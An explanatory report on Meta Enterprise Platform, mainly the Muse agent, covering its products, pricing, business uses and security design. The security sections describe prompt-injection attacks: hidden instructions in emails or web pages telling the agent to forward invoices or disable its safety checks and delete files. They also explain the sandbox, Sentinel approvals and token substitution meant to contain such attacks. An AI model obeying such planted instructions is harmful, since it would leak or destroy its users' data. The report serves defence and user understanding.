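# Meta Enterprise Platform: the Muse agent, Meta Business Agent, the Muse API and Muse Code

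## What Meta Enterprise Platform is and what it bundles

Meta Enterprise Platform is Meta's business line for selling artificial intelligence to companies and software developers. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced it on 28 September 2026 in a post on X. The platform bundles four products that Meta had already launched separately. Muse is a personal AI agent that carries out tasks such as sending email and booking travel. Meta Business Agent answers a company's customers in Meta's messaging apps. The Muse API lets a company's own software use Meta's AI models, and Muse Code is an agent that writes and changes software.

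Zuckerberg called the platform "the next major pillar of our business", as Dina (2026) reported in *"Next major pillar": Zuckerberg launches Meta Enterprise Platform*. The unit would begin by bringing Meta's "full technology stack" to businesses and developers. In the longer extract that Sunil (2026) printed in *Zuckerberg touts 'significant' AI opportunities as Meta launches enterprise platform*, Zuckerberg ended his list of the four products with "and more" but did not specify what else. Meta (2026) said on its news site that the purpose was to help businesses use AI to grow.

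Chirantan "CJ" Desai left the top job at MongoDB, a database company, to run the unit as chief enterprise platform officer, reporting directly to Zuckerberg. Desai had earlier led product and engineering at the internet services company Cloudflare and spent nearly eight years at ServiceNow, which sells workplace software to large organisations.

### The technical terms

All four products are built on language models, which are programs that produce text one token at a time. A token is usually a short word or part of a longer one, and the model chooses each one as a likely continuation of the text so far. Developers train the model on very large amounts of text, then train it further to follow instructions. Sellers commonly charge by the number of tokens that go in and come out.

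A programmer reaches such a model through an API (application programming interface), a fixed format in which one program sends a request to another and receives a reply. A shop's order system, for example, can send each incoming complaint to the model and file the answer without anyone typing into a chat window.

An agent is a language model with software around it, often called a harness, that lets it act. Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to email a reminder to every customer with an overdue invoice. The model writes a request for the list of invoices in a format the harness can recognise. The harness fetches the list through a connector, which is a link to another service such as the accounting program QuickBooks, and adds it to the model's input. The model drafts the emails, and the harness either sends them or first waits for the owner's approval. This cycle repeats until the job is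 done, and each round uses tokens, so a long task costs much more to run than a single answer.

Agents also need somewhere to run programs and keep files. Muse runs in a dedicated virtual machine, according to Foroudian (2026), in *Meta Enterprise Platform Facilitates Business Automation*. A virtual machine is a computer that exists as software inside a larger physical one, with its own files and isolated from other virtual machines on the same hardware.

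Agents are vulnerable to prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in an email, web page or document that the agent will later read, such as an order to forward recent invoices to an outside address. The attack can work because a model receives its user's instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text, and cannot reliably tell the two apart. An agent with access to email and payments may carry out the order, while a model without tools can only give a bad answer. Paul (2026) reported in *Meta enters enterprise AI race with new business agent* that when Meta launched Business Agent in June, the Meta executive Naomi Gleit acknowledged risks in connecting agents deeply to a company's systems and letting them act on its behalf.

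### The four products

Meta released the four products over about three months in 2026, starting with the one for customer service.

| Product | What it does | Who uses it | First launched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Business Agent | Answers questions, recommends products and takes bookings on WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram | A company's customers, after the company has set it up | June 2026 |
| Muse API | Passes requests from a company's software to Muse models and returns the results | Software, which the company's programmers write | July 2026 |
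| Muse Code | Writes and changes code from the terminal (a text-only command window) or inside automated build systems | Programmers | August 2026 |
| Muse | Carries out tasks in a user's accounts and on the web | An owner or employee | September 2026 |

*Meta launches enterprise AI platform to drive business opportunities* (Hutchinson, 2026) described the offering as automated support for a company's internal functions and operations. That description fits Muse, Muse Code and many uses of the API, but Business Agent talks to members of the public who have written to a business and may not have chosen to deal with a machine. Its mistakes therefore reach customers before any employee sees them.

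Descriptions of Business Agent also vary in scope. *Meta hires MongoDB CEO CJ Desai to lead new enterprise AI business* (Deutscher, 2026) describes it as a chatbot that handles enquiries on WhatsApp and has simpler features than the coding agent. In June, Meta said it wanted the agent to complete payments, process bookings and place orders, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Meta Enters Enterprise AI Race with New Business Agent*. Larger companies can use a separate version, Meta Business Agent Platform, to build their own agents and connect them to hundreds of outside systems, including the shop software Shopify and the customer service software Zendesk.

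Muse began as a consumer product. Varghese and Singh (2026), in *Meta taps MongoDB CEO Desai to drive enterprise AI push*, listed its main tasks as shopping, travel booking, email and payments. Many of these are also office tasks, so adapting Muse for the workplace is a small change. On 29 September, the day after announcing the platform, Meta added Muse for Small Business, a set of skills and connectors for business owners.

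Meta introduced a family of models called Muse in April 2026 and gave the agent the same name five months later. "Muse" alone now normally means the agent, and "Muse Spark" means the models. Meta's developer pages call the Muse API the Meta Model API.

### How the parts fit together

The platform has a lower layer of Muse Spark models and an upper layer of agents, each of which combines a model with a harness, tools and rules about what the agent may do. Deutscher reported that the API gives developers access to the same language models that power Meta's agents. A company can therefore buy a finished agent from Meta, or pay to use only the model and build its own agent.

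The choice affects who has to do the safety work. Muse comes with its own virtual machine and with Sentinel, a second program that, according to Foroudian, approves or blocks sensitive actions such as sending an email or making a purchase. Those protections are part of the Muse agent, so a company that builds its own agent on the API has to decide what that agent can reach and when a person must approve a step.

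Because the layers are separate, Meta can also improve several products by replacing one model. Muse Spark 1.3 was released in early September 2026. According to Meta, as relayed by Deutscher, it uses about 25% fewer tokens than its predecessor on coding tasks, partly because it calls external tools less often. An API customer who pays by the token would pay less for the same work if the price per token stayed the same. However, a fault in a shared model can affect every product that uses it.

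By the autumn, Meta had launched Muse Wonder as well as Muse Spark. When Meta (2026) published its third-quarter results on 21 October, Zuckerberg named the launch of Muse Wonder as one of the quarter's milestones and called it "our first frontier model", meaning one that competes with the most capable models. In that statement, he did not link Muse Wonder to any particular enterprise product.

Business Agent probably runs on Muse Spark as of December 2026, but this is an inference. Deutscher's remark about the models behind Meta's agents suggests Muse Spark, and Foroudian calls it the platform's foundation model, but neither names the model that runs Business Agent. A company that tests Muse Spark through the API may not learn how Business Agent will behave with customers, even if Business Agent runs on Muse Spark, because the harness and instructions differ.

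### What Meta has not specified

Meta shared few details about the new business at launch, as Deutscher noted. It gave no combined price for the four products, set no timetable and named no customers. It also did not say whether a company could buy the products under one contract, with one set of accounts and controls, or would have to sign up for each separately. In September 2026 the platform was therefore closer to a sales organisation with an executive in charge than to a product a company could order. The individual products have their own terms and, in some cases, their own prices.

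On the July results call, Zuckerberg talked of selling agents, APIs and computing capacity to businesses, according to Enterprise DNA's *Meta Pivots to Enterprise AI With Agents and Compute*. The September list included agents and an API but not computing capacity. Zuckerberg did count Meta's large infrastructure among the platform's strengths, but he did not make clear whether Meta planned to sell spare data-centre capacity straight away, as Long Yue (龙玥) observed in *挖来MongoDB CEO震惊华尔街，Meta高调进军企业AI业务*, a Chinese-language report on the launch. Earlier reports had said that Meta was considering such sales, following SpaceX, which has signed such agreements with Anthropic and Google.

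Discussing the October results, Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, told analysts that she hoped the platform would become a "new diversified recurring revenue stream". Estrada (2026) reported in *Meta's CFO Susan Li has a new AI customer in mind* that Meta intends to earn that revenue from subscriptions, usage-based APIs and messaging, among other sources. Li expected the opportunity to "develop over multiple years" and said Meta would scale its investment in response to "demonstrated customer demand".

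These remarks describe ways of charging but give no prices. Li has also left room for Meta to spend less if companies are slow to buy. That is ordinary caution for a finance chief, but a customer deciding whether to build its operations on the platform would want to know how long Meta intends to support it, and Li's horizon of several years is not a promise of support for that long.

The only usage figure from the call was for consumers. Zuckerberg said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse within six weeks of its launch, and that about 25% of them used it on any given day. That is roughly 2.5 million daily users. The figure doesn't show how many companies pay for Muse or let their staff use it at work. As of early December 2026, Meta still appeared not to have published a price for the bundle, a description of how it is packaged, a timetable or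 a list of customers.

### Why Meta wants this business

Advertising brought in $196.18 billion of Meta's $200.97 billion revenue in 2025, or nearly 98%. Subscriptions and API fees from companies would give the company income that does not depend on how much advertisers spend.

The cost of computing makes this more pressing. Meta's capital expenditure, the money it puts into data centres and other long-lived assets, nearly doubled from a year earlier in the third quarter of 2026 (Gerut, 2026, *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*), rising from $19.4 billion to $34.9 billion (Estrada). Meta forecast capital expenditure of $135 billion to $145 billion for all of 2026, at least two-thirds of its 2025 revenue. Sunil cites a TechCrunch report that the enterprise business could help Meta earn a return on that investment.

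Meta's total expenses rose 68% in the quarter to $51.6 billion, and its operating margin halved from 40% to 20%. This was partly because of a $9.89 billion charge for a settlement with US states over the effects of social media on teenagers, as Veiga (2026) explained in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*. Without that charge, expenses would have grown by about 36%, still faster than the 26% growth in revenue, and the margin would have been about 35%. Advertising is funding the AI build-out, but the spending is straining Meta's finances. Capital expenditure in the quarter was well above operating income, which would have been about $22.9 billion without the settlement charge. Gerut reported that AI spending was squeezing free cash flow, the cash left after such investment, and Estrada reported that Meta has created a new class of shares partly to help pay for the build-out. Meta is looking for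 a second source of income while advertising is still strong.

Meta's best asset in this market is the businesses that already pay it. It took in $114 billion in advertising revenue in the first half of 2026, and it is easier to sell a new product to an existing customer, as Martin Peers of The Information argued in remarks quoted by Long. The argument is most convincing for Business Agent, which works in the apps where those businesses already advertise and talk to customers. It is weaker for the API and Muse Code, because the people who choose those are usually engineers, and their company's advertising account gives them little reason to choose Meta.

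Peers also saw that Meta's main difficulty is the crowded market it is entering. Cloud providers, established software companies, OpenAI and Anthropic are after the same customers, and Meta does not dominate here as it does in social media advertising. PYMNTS's *Meta Is Coming for Enterprise AI* reports that several of these rivals had already begun placing engineers inside client companies to get AI systems working. OpenAI set up a subsidiary for this with more than $4 billion in initial investment, and Salesforce committed to 1,000 such engineers. PYMNTS judged that Meta was joining late.

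Li is more hopeful about the same market. She told analysts that some of its leading companies did not exist a few years ago and became leaders by investing heavily in models, as Meta has now done. That is a fair reason to think a newcomer can break in, but Meta has a poor record with corporate customers. It shut down Workplace, its collaboration tool for companies, after failing to keep up with Slack. Clara Shih, whom it hired from Salesforce to sell AI tools to businesses, left after a year.

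## What the Muse agent does inside a business

Muse works for one person at a time. An owner or employee sends it a message in the Muse app, on the web or in WhatsApp, and it acts through the accounts that person has connected. Meta's *Introducing Muse*, published with the September launch, gives personal examples, such as selling a car for more money and planning a dinner party. Muse for Small Business uses the same agent. What it can do for a company depends largely on which accounts the owner connects and how well the company keeps its records.

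### From a goal to finished work

A user can ask for a single task, such as sending an email, or describe a longer goal. For a goal, Muse helps the user draw up a plan that fits their time and resources, then works through the steps by itself. A bakery owner who wants more wholesale customers might get a plan to list nearby cafés, prepare a price sheet and draft an email to each café.

Muse can request data directly from services that have a connector, such as last month's orders from Shopify. For other sites, it opens a browser on its virtual machine, reads the pages and fills in forms. The browser reaches many more sites but is less dependable, because a redesigned page or an extra login check can stop the job. Some services also object to bots. The restaurant booking service Resy has warned that it will delete the accounts of people who use them, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse,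 its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). A company could lose sales if a marketplace closed its seller account, so it is worth reading the terms of any marketplace or supplier site before sending Muse there.

Muse runs on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud, so it keeps working after the user closes the app. It contacts the user when something changes or when a sensitive action needs approval. Axios reported that Muse can do lower-risk tasks without asking again if the user has already authorised them. Muse could therefore sort an inbox overnight, but the replies would wait until the owner woke up and approved them.

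In November 2026 Meta added Spaces, each devoted to one topic. The user describes a goal, and Muse builds a tracker, planner or project board that updates itself from connected apps. Owen (2026), in *What Meta's Muse Spaces mean for your daily work*, noted that Meta's examples were personal and that the user's job changes from asking for updates to reviewing them. An office could use a Space to track unpaid invoices, for example. A wrong figure can stay on such a board for weeks if nobody checks it.

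Muse also remembers details from conversations and uses them later without a reminder. In Meta's example, a user mentions a friend's dietary restrictions once, and Muse takes them into account when it sends dinner invitations. In a shop, Muse could remember that a supplier always delivers late or that the owner never discounts a certain product. Users can tell Muse to forget specific things, which they will sometimes need to do because details such as prices go out of date.

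A newer model, Muse Wonder, which Meta released on 12 October, may improve this. The Rundown University's *Muse Wonder* (2026) relays Meta's description of two of its features. Active Memory retrieves relevant context from earlier conversations, and Active Focus helps the model stay with a difficult task, adapt to changes and ask for input. The model went first to the API and Muse Code. The Muse app is getting it separately, starting with subscribers, so free and paying users may get different results from the same request.

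### Connecting a company's accounts

Muse for Small Business can draw on a business's Instagram professional accounts and their analytics, Facebook Pages and Meta ad accounts. According to *Meta gives small businesses an AI agent that knows their work* (Pogorelec, 2026), these connections give the agent context about what the business sells, how the brand communicates and what customers ask about. Few rival agents will start with so much information about a shop that markets itself on Instagram.

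Most of the other connectors link to software that small companies already use. The table combines the lists in *Meta Muse for Small Business Automates Operations* (Foroudian, 2026) and *Meta launches Muse AI for SMBs* (Hutchinson, 2026).

| Kind of information | Connections |
|---|---|
| Audience and advertising | Instagram professional accounts, Facebook Pages, Meta ad accounts |
| Orders and payments | Shopify, Stripe |
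| Bookkeeping | QuickBooks |
| Marketing email and customer records | Klaviyo, HighLevel |
| Messages and meetings | Slack, Zoom, Granola |
| Documents and projects | Notion, Asana, Box, Dropbox |
| Design | Canva, Figma |
| Software code | GitHub |

The user decides how much access each connection gives. With email, for example, the user can let Muse only read messages, or send them as well. A cautious owner would start with read-only access and add more once Muse's drafts have proved reliable.

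Muse supports custom connectors for services outside the list, such as a wholesaler's stock system. *Meta Muse for Small Business Links Shopify and Stripe* (Cross, 2026) describes a Meta programme that lets outside software companies build their own connectors. Even before the small-business launch, a user could give Muse an API credential, a kind of password for software, for any service with a public API. Bland, a company that sells automated phone calls, documents how to do this so that Muse can place calls, send texts and read the results.

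Setting up an API credential takes more skill than clicking on a ready-made connector. Many credentials also give access to a whole account, so the owner should create one with limited access where the service allows it. At the time, Bland also noted that Muse did not list support for Model Context Protocol servers, which use a common standard for linking agents to tools. A company that has built such servers for another agent should check whether Muse can now use them.

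### Uses by business function

**Marketing and advertising.** Muse has the most data to work with in this area. It can compare campaigns, identify which posts and ads do well, and draft the next campaign. Cross reports that new campaigns arrive paused in Ads Manager, Meta's tool for running ads, and start only when the owner activates them.

*Meta outlines Muse AI use cases for businesses* (Hutchinson, 2026) summarises an October 2026 press release in which Meta described the requests it sees most often. Business owners most commonly ask Muse what is and isn't working in their ad campaigns. One of Meta's sample prompts is "Analyze my Meta ads. What are my highest performing ads and why?" Many owners also talk through with Muse how to structure a new campaign with the resources they have. This account of customer use comes from Meta itself, which published it to attract more customers.

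Meta also sells the ads that Muse evaluates, so it earns more when businesses spend more on them. If Muse recommends a larger ad budget, the owner should compare the sales that Meta credits to the ads with the orders in Shopify. Advertising platforms can credit their ads with purchases that customers would have made anyway.

Some of this is available without Muse. In August 2026 Meta's separate Meta AI assistant gained tools for analysing Instagram content and ads, along with access to Google Workspace email, calendars and documents. According to Axios' *Meta's new Mac app helps influencers and small biz harness AI* (2026), one of Meta's suggested prompts is for a report every Monday on which Instagram content has worked best.

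**Finance.** Muse can review a company's financial performance and point out unusual expenses, such as a software subscription that has doubled in price or a supplier's invoice that appears twice. Meta also suggested using it to manage cash flow. Muse relies on existing records, so a cost entered in the wrong QuickBooks category can lead to a wrong answer.

**Sales.** An owner can ask Muse to look at sales alongside campaigns and social media activity, or give it the goal of finding new customers. Since November, Muse has also been able to phone businesses in the United States for paying subscribers, for example to ask several suppliers for a quote. *What Muse's paid-only AI phone calls mean for you* (Owen, 2026) cites a TechCrunch report that many businesses hang up on AI callers, and suggests trying the feature on unimportant calls first. Meta Business Agent, rather than Muse, answers the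 company's own customers in Meta's messaging apps.

**Email and calendar.** Muse can flag messages that need a response and write first drafts. On the October results call, Zuckerberg said that connecting Muse to email and calendars was a popular use besides shopping, according to the Ukrainian-language report *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів* (Сизов, 2026). He was talking about users in general, many of whom presumably connected personal inboxes.

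**Planning.** Muse can turn sales, campaign and social media data into a draft growth plan. Foroudian lists "run my business" among the goals an owner can assign. A goal that broad leaves Muse to decide what counts as success. A narrower goal, such as "sell the remaining winter stock by the end of February without going below cost", would give Muse a deadline and a price floor, and would let the owner see whether the plan had worked.

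### An example: why profit fell

Suppose the owner of an online candle shop has connected Shopify, QuickBooks, Stripe and a Meta ad account to Muse, and asks it why the shop's profit fell from October to November. The shop and its figures are invented, but Muse does offer these connections.

Muse first has to work out which figures it needs. Profit is sales minus costs, so it needs the sales and costs for both months. Shopify has the orders, discounts and refunds. QuickBooks has the cost of stock, the rent and the wages, Stripe has the payment fees, and the ad account shows what the shop spent on each campaign. The owner gave Muse access to these accounts earlier, so it can probably read them without asking again.

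| | October | November |
|---|---|---|
| Orders | 1,000 | 1,050 |
| Average order | $40 | $36 |
| Sales | $40,000 | $37,800 |
| Cost of stock | $16,000 | $16,800 |
| Advertising | $4,000 | $5,500 |
| Payment fees | $1,200 | $1,100 |
| Rent, wages and other costs | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| Profit | $6,800 | $2,400 |

Even this step can go wrong. Shopify and Stripe both record the same sales, so adding their totals together would count the money twice. Stripe also pays out some days after the customer orders, so late October sales can show up in November. If the bookkeeper entered a large delivery of Christmas stock as a November cost, profit would look low even though the shop had lost nothing.

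If the figures are accurate, Muse can account for the $4,400. The shop sold more in November but earned less per order. At October's average of $40, the 1,050 orders would have brought in $42,000, so the lower average cost the shop $4,200. Advertising cost another $1,500. The 50 extra orders would have earned $1,200 at October's prices after the cost of stock, and payment fees fell by $100, which together offset part of the loss.

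Finding the reasons takes more inference. Shopify might show that a 10% discount code began on 1 November, which would explain the smaller orders. The ad account might show a new campaign in the same week. If that campaign produced all 50 extra orders, each one cost $30 in advertising and earned $20 after stock costs, so the campaign lost $10 per order. But the discount might have brought in those customers, or they might have come anyway to buy Christmas presents. With only two months of data, Muse cannot distinguish between these explanations, and it should tell the owner so.

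Muse could then draft a short explanation of the fall, a cheaper version of the ad campaign and an email asking the candle supplier for a better price on a larger order. The owner has to decide whether to end the discount, activate the new campaign and send the email. These decisions depend on things that may not be in any account. For example, the owner may have accepted a poor month to win customers who will come back in the spring. If the owner tells Muse this, it can consider it when the same question comes up in December.

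### Reviews and tests

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published an independent test of how reliably Muse does this kind of work. The early reviews looked mainly at personal use. In *How to get started with Meta's new AI agent, Muse*, Bell (2026) tried it for a few days and found very little learning curve. A Lenny's Newsletter review, summarised in ClawBeat's *Muse review* (2026), covered calendar management, personal goals, a family morning newsletter and shopping in the browser, and praised Muse's design for consumers. An easy start helps an owner without technical staff, but it does not show that Muse reads a set of accounts correctly.

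Moore (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg's Muse personal AI agent is a work accessory*, was much less impressed and doubted that the agent's designers understood real work. The opinion piece dates from the week of the launch, before the business connectors existed, so it has little bearing on how well they work.

The closest thing to a test of office work used the newer model, Muse Wonder, in Muse Code instead of the Muse agent. The Rundown University gave the model a brief for a workshop, checked its agenda and budget, then changed the requirements until the original plan became impossible. All three answers passed the checks. The test allowed no tools or outside actions, so it did not involve connectors, a browser or a company's real records.

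A company can run its own small test by picking a few past months whose results its accountant has already explained, asking Muse the same question several times and comparing the answers. Repeating the question matters because an agent can read different data or draw a different conclusion each time.

### Plans, prices and countries

Muse is free for most uses, but Meta does not appear to have published the free allowance. Owen, following TechCrunch, puts the cheapest paid plan in November 2026 at $20 a month, with 500 million "Muse tokens" a week. A $100 plan raises this to 3 billion.

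If a Muse token is the same as an ordinary model token, a job in which the model reads 100,000 tokens at each of 50 steps would use 5 million tokens, and the $20 plan would cover about 100 such jobs a week. But Meta may count tokens differently for different models or features, and TechCrunch did not explain how phone calls count towards the limit.

These prices may change as Meta works out how to make money from Muse. Zuckerberg told analysts in October that Muse would need a lot of computing power in the near term, and that he eventually expected it to earn more per user than the few hundred dollars a year that Meta's existing apps bring in. He plans to keep it free for most people, charge heavy users for more tokens or better models, and take a share of the purchases it makes. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, reported that businesses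 would pay this fee when Muse helps complete a sale. A retailer could therefore pay for Muse without using it itself, if its customers buy through Muse.

Muse was available in the following places by early December 2026:

| Place | Launch in 2026 |
|---|---|
| United States | 8 September |
| Canada | 18 September |
| Japan | 23 October |
| United Kingdom | 25 November |
| European Union | 7 December |

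The Canadian date comes from *Meta's Muse AI Agent Is Now Available in Canada* (Blake, 2026). *Meta Launches AI Agent 'Muse' in Japan* (AiSeek, 2026) describes a gradual rollout there, with links to major Japanese web services. *Meta Launches Muse in UK With 18-and-Over Access* (Cole, 2026) reports that only people aged 18 or over can use Muse in Britain. Meta announced the European launch in *Meet Muse* (2026), using examples of consumer errands such as booking a ski weekend in the French Alps.

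Free Press Journal's *Meta Muse India Pricing Tipped* reported likely prices of ₹1,799 and ₹8,999 a month while Indian users were still on a waiting list. Meta had not confirmed those prices. Features can also differ by country, so a company outside the United States should check that the ones it needs work there. For example, Muse makes phone calls only to US businesses.

### Sign-ups and business use

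Meta does not appear to have updated its October figure of more than 10 million sign-ups since Muse reached Japan and Europe. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* reports, from internal data collected some weeks after the launch, that more than 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week and more than 4 million used it in some way. These weekly figures are a better guide to regular use than sign-ups.

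The weekly figures also mix private and business users, so the main evidence of business use comes from Meta itself. Hutchinson reported that Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, said many small business owners, including plumbers, grocery store owners and farmers, were already using Muse to work more efficiently. That is believable for a free product with millions of users, but "many" could mean a few thousand or several hundred thousand. His statement also doesn't show how many of them connected their accounts or kept using Muse after the first week.

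### Team accounts and administrator controls

The business version of Muse that Meta has announced is for owners of small companies. Meta's *The Future Is for Everyone* (2026) calls it "a personal AI agent". As of early December 2026, Meta does not appear to have announced a version with team accounts, shared permissions or administrator controls, though it may be discussing such arrangements privately with large customers.

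That design suits someone who runs a shop alone. In a company with 50 employees, each person would probably have their own Muse, with separate connections and memory, and no one else would approve its actions. The finance manager could not set Muse to require a second approval for payments above a certain amount. When an employee resigned, company information could remain in the memory of a Muse they still control.

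Employees have already put company information into Muse. *Meta Muse AI stops sharing feature as corporate leaks exposed* (Human Resources Director, October 2026) reported that researchers had found thousands of shared AI chats in public internet records, including some with data on employee absences. Muse's sharing feature stopped after the discovery. Without administrator controls, an employer would struggle to find out which employees had shared such chats.

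Until Meta offers such controls, a company has to set limits in the services Muse connects to. Administrators of Slack and Google Workspace, for example, can restrict which outside applications staff may link to their work accounts. They cannot stop an employee from copying a document into Muse on a personal phone, so the company also needs a written rule about what staff may share with Muse. A larger company that wants central control can instead use the Muse API to build its own agent with its own safeguards.

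## How Muse is isolated, supervised and kept from passwords

A company cannot yet manage its employees' Muse accounts centrally, so it relies on the protections Meta builds into each one. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026), published on launch day, describes these protections. Sheasha is a vice president at Meta Superintelligence Labs, Meta's AI division, so this is Meta's own description, though outsiders have since tested parts of it.

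Meta's engineers assumed that an attacker might already have misled the agent, and tried to limit the damage it could then do. This assumption was reasonable, since Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* found that an earlier version of the model, like many competing models, was susceptible to prompt injection when it worked as an agent. Better training makes such failures rarer but doesn't rule them out. Meta therefore put the main limits in ordinary software around the model, where hidden text in an email can't override them.

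### A separate computer for each user

Each user gets a Muse Secure VM, a Linux virtual machine in Meta's cloud. It holds the user's files, conversations and credentials for connected services, and the Muse apps connect to it directly.

The language model runs on servers outside the virtual machine, which must send them the text the model needs at each step. XenoSpectrum's *MetaのAI「Muse」は一人1台のクラウドPCで動く* (2026), a Japanese article that compares Meta's description with what users found on their own machines, explains that the web browser also runs in a separate virtual environment. Muse controls the browser through an intermediary service and cannot run arbitrary code on the pages it visits. This makes it harder for a malicious page to reach the user's files from the browser.

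The users who inspected their machines found two virtual processors and about 7.7 GiB of memory, and one of them found about 100 GB of permanent storage. Meta does not guarantee any of these figures. The user who found the permanent storage also saw a system update replace the virtual machine and attach the old storage to the new one.

The virtual machine mainly protects users from one another and Meta's systems from users. It does much less against an attack that stays inside one account, and a business owner's account may contain the company's email, bookkeeping and customer list.

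### The agent's cell

Inside the virtual machine, Meta separates the agent from the programs that supervise it. The agent and its tools run in what Sheasha calls the runtime cell. This is a container, a closed-off part of the operating system with its own files and restricted powers. On Linux, the administrator account, known as root, can normally change anything. Muse can have root powers inside the cell, but outside it the system treats that account as an ordinary user. Meta also blocks some requests from programs in the cell to the core of the operating system, since attackers often use such requests to break out of containers.

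Sentinel, the credential store and the database of Muse's history all run outside the cell. The hatch-safety program, named after Hatch, Meta's internal name for Muse, also runs outside it. It uses separate AI models to check the text going into and out of the main language model, partly to catch prompt injection. These models can also miss an attack, so the other layers still matter.

A web page could contain hidden instructions for Muse to switch off its safety checks and delete everything it can find. If the model obeys, it can damage the files in its own workspace, though Meta continuously backs up the user's data. It should not be able to alter Sentinel or open the credential store. However, the cell and the supervising programs share one virtual machine, so an attacker who took over the whole machine would control them all.

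Muse Code has a separate sandbox of its own.

### Sentinel and the request for approval

Muse cannot send anything to the internet or to a connected service until Sentinel has checked it. Axios reported that Sentinel can allow the action, block it or ask the user. According to SiliconANGLE, it first looks for an existing policy that covers the action and asks for approval if it finds none. Policies come from both Meta and the user. A permission can apply to a particular task, service or transaction, or last for a set time. A user might let Muse read QuickBooks indefinitely but allow it to email customers only while it works on one overdue invoice.

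The approval request goes straight to the user without passing through the language model. David Singleton, Meta's vice president of engineering for consumer AI products, has said this protects against prompt injection. If Muse wrote the request itself, an attacker could manipulate it into making a $5,000 payment look like a $50 one. Sentinel can show the real amount because it handles the outgoing request, but it cannot verify that the company owes the money.

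Meta's advice to developers, called the Agents Rule of Two, shows why this supervision is needed. Under the rule, an agent that works without supervision should have at most two of three abilities: reading material from untrusted sources, reaching private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating with the outside world. An attacker needs all three to turn a hostile message into a theft. Muse uses all three when it reads a stranger's email, looks in the company's accounts and sends a reply, so under the rule it needs a person's approval or another reliable check. Each standing permission that lets Muse act without asking removes some of that supervision.

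Asking for permission every time can make people less careful about what they approve. Anthropic found that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved about 93% of permission requests and became less attentive as the requests piled up. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure does not measure mistaken approvals. Meta does not appear to have published a similar figure for Muse. Still, an owner who has just approved 30 routine emails is likely to skim the next one. A sensible compromise is to let Muse read freely from a few services and require approval only for payments, deletions and messages to people outside the company.

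### How Muse uses a password without seeing it

When an owner connects a service, the virtual machine puts the password or access token in the credential store, outside the agent's cell. An access token is a long code that a service accepts in place of a password. According to Columbus (2026), in *Meta patched Muse’s zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility*, Sentinel inserts the real token only at the edge of the network, as a request leaves. Until then, the agent uses a stand-in, which the Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi calls a surrogate token.

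Suppose Muse needs last month's orders from Shopify. It writes a request that contains the stand-in. Sentinel checks that the owner has given permission, replaces the stand-in with the real token and sends the request. Shopify recognises the token and returns the orders for Muse to read. The token never appears in the text the language model works on.

According to Meta, the credential store also covers passwords that a user types into Muse's browser. At launch, Meta promised support for the password manager 1Password, so Muse could use logins the owner already had.

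A hidden instruction in an email cannot make Muse reveal the QuickBooks password, because Muse does not have it. This matters because someone with a stolen password could log in from anywhere until the owner changed it. But Muse can still read and change the accounts, so an attacker who misleads it may get the same result without the password, within whatever Sentinel allows.

### One-time cards for purchases

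Muse can pay through Link, a digital wallet made by the payments company Stripe. The owner's real card details stay in the wallet. For each purchase, Link creates a card number that works only once, and Muse gives that number to the seller. The seller charges it like any other card, and Link takes the money from the owner's real card. Anyone who later steals the number from the seller's customer records can't use it.

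The one-time number limits what a dishonest seller can do after a purchase, but the payment will still go through if Muse orders 500 boxes instead of 50. Link's purchase protections may help with some problems. For eligible purchases, Meta lists cover for damaged or lost items and for price drops, along with free returns and a return guarantee. Those terms suit shopping better than business bills, and Meta doesn't list cover for payments to fraudsters.

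Many suppliers also ask to be paid by bank transfer, which a one-time card number cannot protect. An owner who lets Muse start transfers through a bank's website would have to rely on Sentinel's approval request and the bank's checks.

### The audit trail

Meta promises each user a complete audit trail of what Muse has done and what it plans to do. Seeing the planned actions gives an owner the chance to stop a mistake before it happens. If a customer complains about an odd email, for example, the owner can check the past actions to see whether Muse sent it and for which task.

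However, only the individual user can see this record. In September 2026, Columbus found no way to export it to the software that a company's security team uses to collect logs, and no link to tools that watch for confidential data leaving the company. The security team would have to ask the employee to show them the record, which is awkward if they are investigating that employee.

Gear Live (2026) raised a more basic objection, that Meta runs both Sentinel and the agent and writes the audit trail itself. An owner can partly address this by checking the trail against records that Meta does not control, such as the sent folder in the company's email account or the change history in QuickBooks.

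The way an employee connects a service to Muse affects what the company can see. Many services use OAuth, where the user signs in and agrees to give an application access. Administrators can often see a list of these agreements. If an employee gives Muse an API key instead, there is no OAuth agreement, so the connection won't appear on that list. Columbus advises security teams to check records of which API keys a service has issued and how people have used them.

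### An example: paying a supplier's invoice

Suppose a packaging supplier emails the candle shop an invoice for $1,840, with a link to its payment page. The owner has connected email and QuickBooks, stored a password for the supplier's site and set up Link. The owner tells Muse to pay the invoice if it matches an order. Meta has described the checks only in general terms, so the permissions and wording in this table are illustrative.

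| What Muse requests | What Sentinel compares it with | What the owner sees | What the trail might record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the supplier's email | Permission to read email | Nothing | Email read, with the time |
| Find the order in QuickBooks | Permission to read the accounts | Nothing | Order looked up |
| Log in to the supplier's site | Permission to use that login | A request, if this is the first time | Login to the site, without the password |
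| Pay $1,840 by card | No standing permission for purchases | The supplier, the amount and a choice to approve or refuse | The request, the owner's answer and the payment |
| Email the supplier to confirm | No standing permission to send email | The draft and its recipient | The message and the approval |

Muse reads the invoice, finds the order, compares the amounts and fills in the payment form on its own. The owner makes two or three decisions, the most important of which is about the payment.

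A fraudster can still exploit that decision. Suppose the email comes from someone who has copied a real invoice from the supplier and changed the link to a payment page with a very similar name. Muse finds a matching order for $1,840 because the invoice details are real. It has no stored password for the new site, which should be a warning, but the fake page may not require a login. Sentinel correctly reports a payment of $1,840, and the owner approves it because the amount is right and the name looks right. The one-time card prevents further charges, but the first $1,840 is gone. The owner would do better to look up the supplier's payment page separately before approving a payment to a new address.

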